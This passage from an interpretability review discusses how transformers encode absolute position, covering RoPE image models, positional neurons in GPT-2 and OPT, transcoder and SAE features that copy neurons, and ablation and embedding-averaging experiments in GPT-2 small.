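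The RoPE models still encode absolute position. At block 4, linear probes identified the correct row for 36 to 75 per cent of patches, compared with 7 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 95 to 100 per cent for patches in an edge row or column of the image, and 14 to 56 per cent in the centre. Mannes and colleagues conclude that the models derive absolute position from the border, where a patch has neighbours on only one side. A language model could use the start of a text in the same way.

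RoPE models can also recover position after losing it. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six blocks, 50 to 71 per cent of the spatial structure had returned by the last block. When they removed the position features at block 2 of the models with added embeddings, the structure did not return. A RoPE model applies the rotations in every block, whereas an added embedding enters only once.

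Mannes and colleagues tested another model with both RoPE and a position embedding, and their result differed from what Gu and colleagues found in the hybrid they trained. At block 4, a probe identified the exact position of 85 per cent of the model's patches. When Mannes and colleagues removed the embedding, this fell to 4 per cent. RoPE had evidently not suppressed the embedding's position information by that point.

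These results are limited evidence about language models because images differ from text. The grid has 14 rows and 14 columns, so no patch is more than six steps from an edge along either axis. A token may be thousands of steps from the start of its text, and a model generating text has no access to the end. Absolute position may also be more useful in an image, where the main object is often near the centre, than in prose, where a sentence means much the same on any page.

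Vision transformers also have no causal mask, so their patches cannot estimate position from the number of patches before them. The lack of narrow position features in RoPE image models is therefore no reason to doubt the context trackers in Gemma, which has a causal mask.

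## How do positional neurons relate to position features, and does the model use them?

GPT-2's positional neurons and the position features at its input depend on the same positional embeddings. A layer-0 feature describes those embeddings before any neuron has acted on them. A positional neuron writes a new vector, which becomes part of the input to an SAE trained on a later layer. That SAE may represent the vector with a separate feature.

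| | Positional neuron | Layer-0 position feature |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | The language model | A dictionary fitted afterwards |
| Input | Residual stream after the block's attention layer | Token embedding plus positional embedding |
| Output | Added to the residual stream | Used only to rebuild the SAE's input |
| Location | Mostly blocks 0 to 2 in GPT-2, two groups of blocks in OPT | Before block 0 |
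| Score | Mutual information between activity and position | Highest average activation at any position |
| Typical response | One or more ranges, or everything before or after a boundary | One range within 128 tokens |

Chughtai and Lau started by recreating Gurnee and colleagues' plot of positional neurons, using SAE features instead. The plots look similar, but this is weak evidence that the features correspond to the neurons, since both would show ranges of positions even if no feature matched any neuron. Chughtai and Lau did not compare individual features with neurons.

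*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* suggests that positional neurons and position features are connected, but calls this speculative. It found a wave in GPT-2 small's average feature activation that repeats about twice over 1,024 tokens in most layers, but four times in layers 1 to 3. If these layers are the inputs to blocks 1 to 3, as in Bloom's SAEs, they come directly after the blocks that contain most of the positional neurons.

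Positional neurons could cause this doubling. Two neurons tuned to opposite sides of a circle are each active once per turn, so their combined activity peaks twice. But an SAE that represents a wave with two opposite features would have the same doubled average even without positional neurons. Subtracting the positional neurons' outputs from the activations and recomputing the average would help distinguish these explanations.

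### What would show a match?

A match should first be visible in the weights. A feature that represents neuron j's contribution in the next layer should have a decoder vector pointing in the same direction as the neuron's output weights, w_out,j. Chance is easy to rule out because, in 768 dimensions, the closest of 24,576 random vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with w_out,j.

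Correlated activations are less convincing evidence, because any two units that are active from position 200 to 260 will correlate strongly, even if they respond to different things within that range. A better test would subtract each unit's average activation at each position and correlate what remains. This would show whether both units depart from their usual pattern on the same texts.

Similar response curves can be misleading when comparing neurons with features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the response of a feature for position within a line in Gemma 3 4B had a correlation above 0.7 with the responses of 462 neurons, but none of those neurons had matching input weights.

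An intervention would test the connection directly. Ignoring normalisation, setting neuron j to zero lowers the input to feature i in the next layer by

a_j · (w_enc,i · w_out,j)

where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_enc,i is the feature's encoder vector. If the feature represents the neuron's output, it should weaken wherever the neuron would have been active. For a layer-0 feature, the test has to run the other way: one would remove the feature from the model's input and measure the positional neuron. An effect would show that the neuron depends on what the feature describes, not that the two are the same unit.

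No one appears to have run these tests for absolute position by late 2026. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide a more complete comparison for arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 24 per cent. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 each had a decoder vector closely aligned with one of the 28 neurons, and the features' responses to different pairs of numbers had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the neurons.

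Removing the contributions of all 87 features reduced accuracy to 31 per cent, nearly as much as zeroing the neurons did. Removing only the 63 aligned features reduced it to 75 per cent. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. That view is hard to reconcile with the much larger effect of removing both groups together. The two groups may partly substitute for each other, and positional neurons could also partly substitute for one another.

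### Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' neurons. The gated neurons in these models can have positive or negative outputs. When the output is large and positive, the neuron is responding approximately to the sum of its two input weight vectors. When the output is large and negative, it is responding approximately to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

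A transcoder feature counted as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, either 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. The table gives results from two-thirds of the way through the layers of several models, using the 0.6 threshold.

| Model | Neuron features as share of dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
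| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for most activations because they are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. They also seem to account for most of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the transcoder and the MLP. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features.

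A search for features that copy positional neurons should compare input weights as well as output weights, since a feature can have similar output weights to a neuron without being a copy of it. In a sample of neuron-feature pairs with closely aligned output directions, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active. The median AUC was about 0.61, not much better than guessing, when the input weights had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and about 0.998 when the similarity was above 0.85.

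These results make it plausible that a transcoder trained on a model with positional neurons would learn features for them. But none of the 13 transcoders was trained on GPT-2 or OPT, and neuron features are usually less common in early layers, where GPT-2's positional neurons are. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, with the threshold at 0.7, neuron features made up 22 per cent of active features in the first half of the model and 53 per cent in the second. Two of the 13 transcoders had the opposite pattern.

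The implications for SAEs are less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer and compared the features with the neurons' output weights. They found that 4.4 per cent of features matched a neuron at a looser threshold of 0.5, and these features accounted for 19 per cent of activations. They did not examine SAEs for the residual stream, in which other researchers found position features in GPT-2 and Gemma. Features at layer 0 cannot match a neuron in this way, because no neuron has contributed to that SAE's input.

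Matching a neuron could make a position feature more reproducible. In the two SAEs, which differed only in their random starting weights, 83 per cent of the features that matched a neuron recurred, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others. If a neuron fixed the boundaries of a position feature's range, a second SAE would be more likely to find the same boundaries. But recurrence alone does not show that a feature copies a neuron, since one type of transcoder had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features.

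Training choices also affect how often features match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder vectors to neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of encoder vectors with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Such matches could be left over from the initialization.

### Decoding, representing and relying on position

Whether a model uses a positional neuron or position feature is a separate question from whether the two match. Three claims are easy to run together here:

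- **Position can be decoded.** A researcher can train a probe to recover it from the model's activations.
- **A unit represents position.** The activation of a particular neuron or feature follows position across different texts.
- **The model relies on that unit.** Changing the unit's activation changes the model's predictions because the position signal is wrong or missing.

The probes on NoPos models and RoPE encoders support the first claim. They show that information is available, but a probe may combine hundreds of dimensions that the model never combines. The activation patterns of positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2, the features at GPT-2's input, and the context trackers in Gemma support the second claim. None of these findings establishes the third.

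Experiments can also show that a model relies on position without identifying the unit responsible. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found that GPT-2 small predicts text less accurately if its positional embeddings are set to zero or shuffled, but both changes disrupt every attention head and neuron that uses the embeddings. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count are more specific, but they changed a whole subspace, and the count concerns position within a line. The closest evidence for the third claim for absolute position comes from swapping features in vision transformers, but that experiment tested a group of features together, and in image models rather than language models.

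### Removing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues ran the ablation that comes closest to testing positional neurons in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of all universal neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, raised GPT-2 small's loss substantially. When they removed universal neurons from one layer at a time, removing those in the first layer (block 0) had by far the largest effect.

Block 0 contains many of GPT-2's positional neurons, but they may not contribute to this effect. The most common universal neurons in the first two layers are unigram neurons, which respond to particular words. Removing all the universal neurons from block 0 therefore removes a lot of information about words, which could account for the entire effect.

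Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons hardly changed GPT-2 small's predictions. Taken literally, this means the model worked almost normally without about 95 per cent of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. The result would be more plausible if they had removed only a control group the same size as the universal set, but the paper does not describe one.

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights, so removing one may have a larger effect simply because it adds a longer vector to the residual stream. A fair control would compare universal neurons with others in the same layer that have similarly large weights and similar activation frequencies.

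Nandan and colleagues suggest that future work remove each family of universal neurons separately. If removing the positional neurons had only a small effect, that result would be hard to interpret, because the positional embedding would still be in the residual stream and other neurons might supply similar information. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point about neurons that respond to the previous token, where redundant paths also complicate ablation.

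Changing the neurons' position signal would be more informative than removing it. In OPT-125M, for example, one could give the ten neurons in block 1 the activations they normally have 200 tokens later. If the model relies on them for absolute position, its attention patterns in later blocks, or its predictions, should shift towards those normal for the later position. The same replacement in ten other neurons, matched for the size of their output, would show how much of the change comes from the disturbance itself.

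### How precisely does GPT-2 need its positional embeddings?

Another test made GPT-2 small's position embeddings less precise. Each group of ten neighbouring positions received the average of its ten position vectors, so the embedding no longer distinguished between them, yet the model's output stayed almost the same. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", the model still gave "apple" or a close variant more than 99 per cent probability as the first word, and when the order was reversed, it predicted "orange". Groups of 20 also worked, and performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

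Repeating words in the right order depends partly on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. The clearest example is head 11 in block 4. On average, it gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as a token at any other distance. Its attention pattern hardly changes when groups of ten tokens share a position vector.

The causal mask can supply the missing precision. If a head attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones, it outputs the average of their position vectors. This average generally changes with each new token, even if ten tokens share the same vector. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in blocks 0 to 3 disrupts head 11's pattern, although the embeddings are intact. Head 11 therefore depends on information that earlier attention layers pass forward.

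Heads in earlier blocks identify the previous token less reliably. Head 2 in block 2 gives higher scores to later positions in the current token's neighbourhood. The mask excludes everything after the current token, and the head gives a low score to tokens that match the current one. The previous token therefore usually gets the highest score, but such heads make mistakes when a word occurs twice in a row.

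This mechanism requires a precise position signal by block 2. Averaging the signal in groups of ten after blocks 0 and 1 severely disrupts head 2. The same averaging just before block 4 does little damage to head 11, because earlier heads have already marked the previous token.

Some positional neurons are in blocks 0 and 1, so they might contribute to the signal that reaches block 2. The experiment does not separate their contribution from that of the attention heads. The model tolerates averaged embeddings, but this is not evidence that the neurons don't contribute, because averaging over ten positions would barely affect them.

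In the earlier example of a circle with a period of 300 positions, the unit is active over ranges about 61 positions wide. Averaging ten neighbouring vectors makes them only 0.2 per cent shorter and moves the edges of each range by about five positions at most. Averaging 100 vectors makes them 17 per cent shorter and leaves only three distinct vectors per turn of the circle. The unit would then either never activate or be active across a whole group of 100 positions. GPT-2's performance breaks down at roughly this scale, but such coarse averaging also disrupts attention heads directly.

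Redundancy can hide a unit's role, as an intervention on head 11 illustrates. When a prompt asks GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model normally predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99 per cent probability. Redirecting the head's attention so that "pirate" appears to follow "ninja" has little effect by itself. Doubling the head's output as well makes "pirate" the most likely word, at 65 per cent. Later layers presumably also use the earlier previous-token heads, which the intervention leaves unchanged. Removing a single positional neuron might have little effect for the same reason, even if the model normally uses it.

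### Position in neurons that respond to context

Position vectors also help determine the activity of neurons that detect something else. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separated the effects of position and content in the attention heads of GPT-2 small's block 0. For a given current token, the score of an earlier token is approximately the sum of a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on its identity. The softmax takes exponentials, which turn this sum into a product. The attention weight from position n to position i is then

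a(n,i) = k(n,i) · c(x_i) / Σ_j k(n,j) · c(x_j)

Here x_i is the token at position i, and c(x_i) is the contribution of its content. The positional kernel k(n,i) gives the attention each position would receive if content made no difference. The separation is approximate because normalisation mixes position and content, but it typically puts only about 5 per cent of the attention on the wrong positions.

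Gibson found three types of kernel: some favour nearby tokens, some weight tokens almost evenly, and some favour recent tokens but decay slowly with distance. Six heads with slowly decaying kernels depend only weakly on content. The denominator in the formula is fairly stable for these heads because it averages over many tokens. If a kernel gave 500 tokens equal weight and their content values were independent, the denominator's standard deviation would be 4.5 per cent of a single value's.

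With stable denominators, the heads' combined input to a neuron is approximately a weighted sum over the preceding tokens:

Σ_i k(n,i) · u(x_i)

u(x_i) is how much a token raises or lowers the neuron's input. Gibson calculated these values from the model's weights, using a single calibration text to estimate the denominators, and selected more than 100 neurons that respond strongly to the surrounding text.

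Neuron 704 in block 0, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "whilst" and "BBC" raise its input, while "color", "gotten" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson identified its role without having seen it activate.

The approximation is accurate enough to be useful. On 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions of the six heads was 0.95, and the predictions left 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. The predictions were less reliable for texts with an unusual proportion of common function words, such as the Bible.

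The kernels tend to keep their shape as the current token moves through the text. The heads therefore use absolute position vectors mainly to measure distance, which gives neuron 704 a summary of recent words wherever the current token is. Gibson selected the neurons with the current token fixed as "the" at the middle position, so the analysis does not test whether their responses also vary with absolute position.

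The attention heads in block 0 use the positional embeddings before the model's first MLP layer runs, so this use cannot depend on positional neurons. Damage to the embeddings could therefore also impair neurons that aren't positional, such as one for British spelling. If GPT-2's loss rises after such damage, that is evidence that the model relies on position, but not that it relies on positional neurons.
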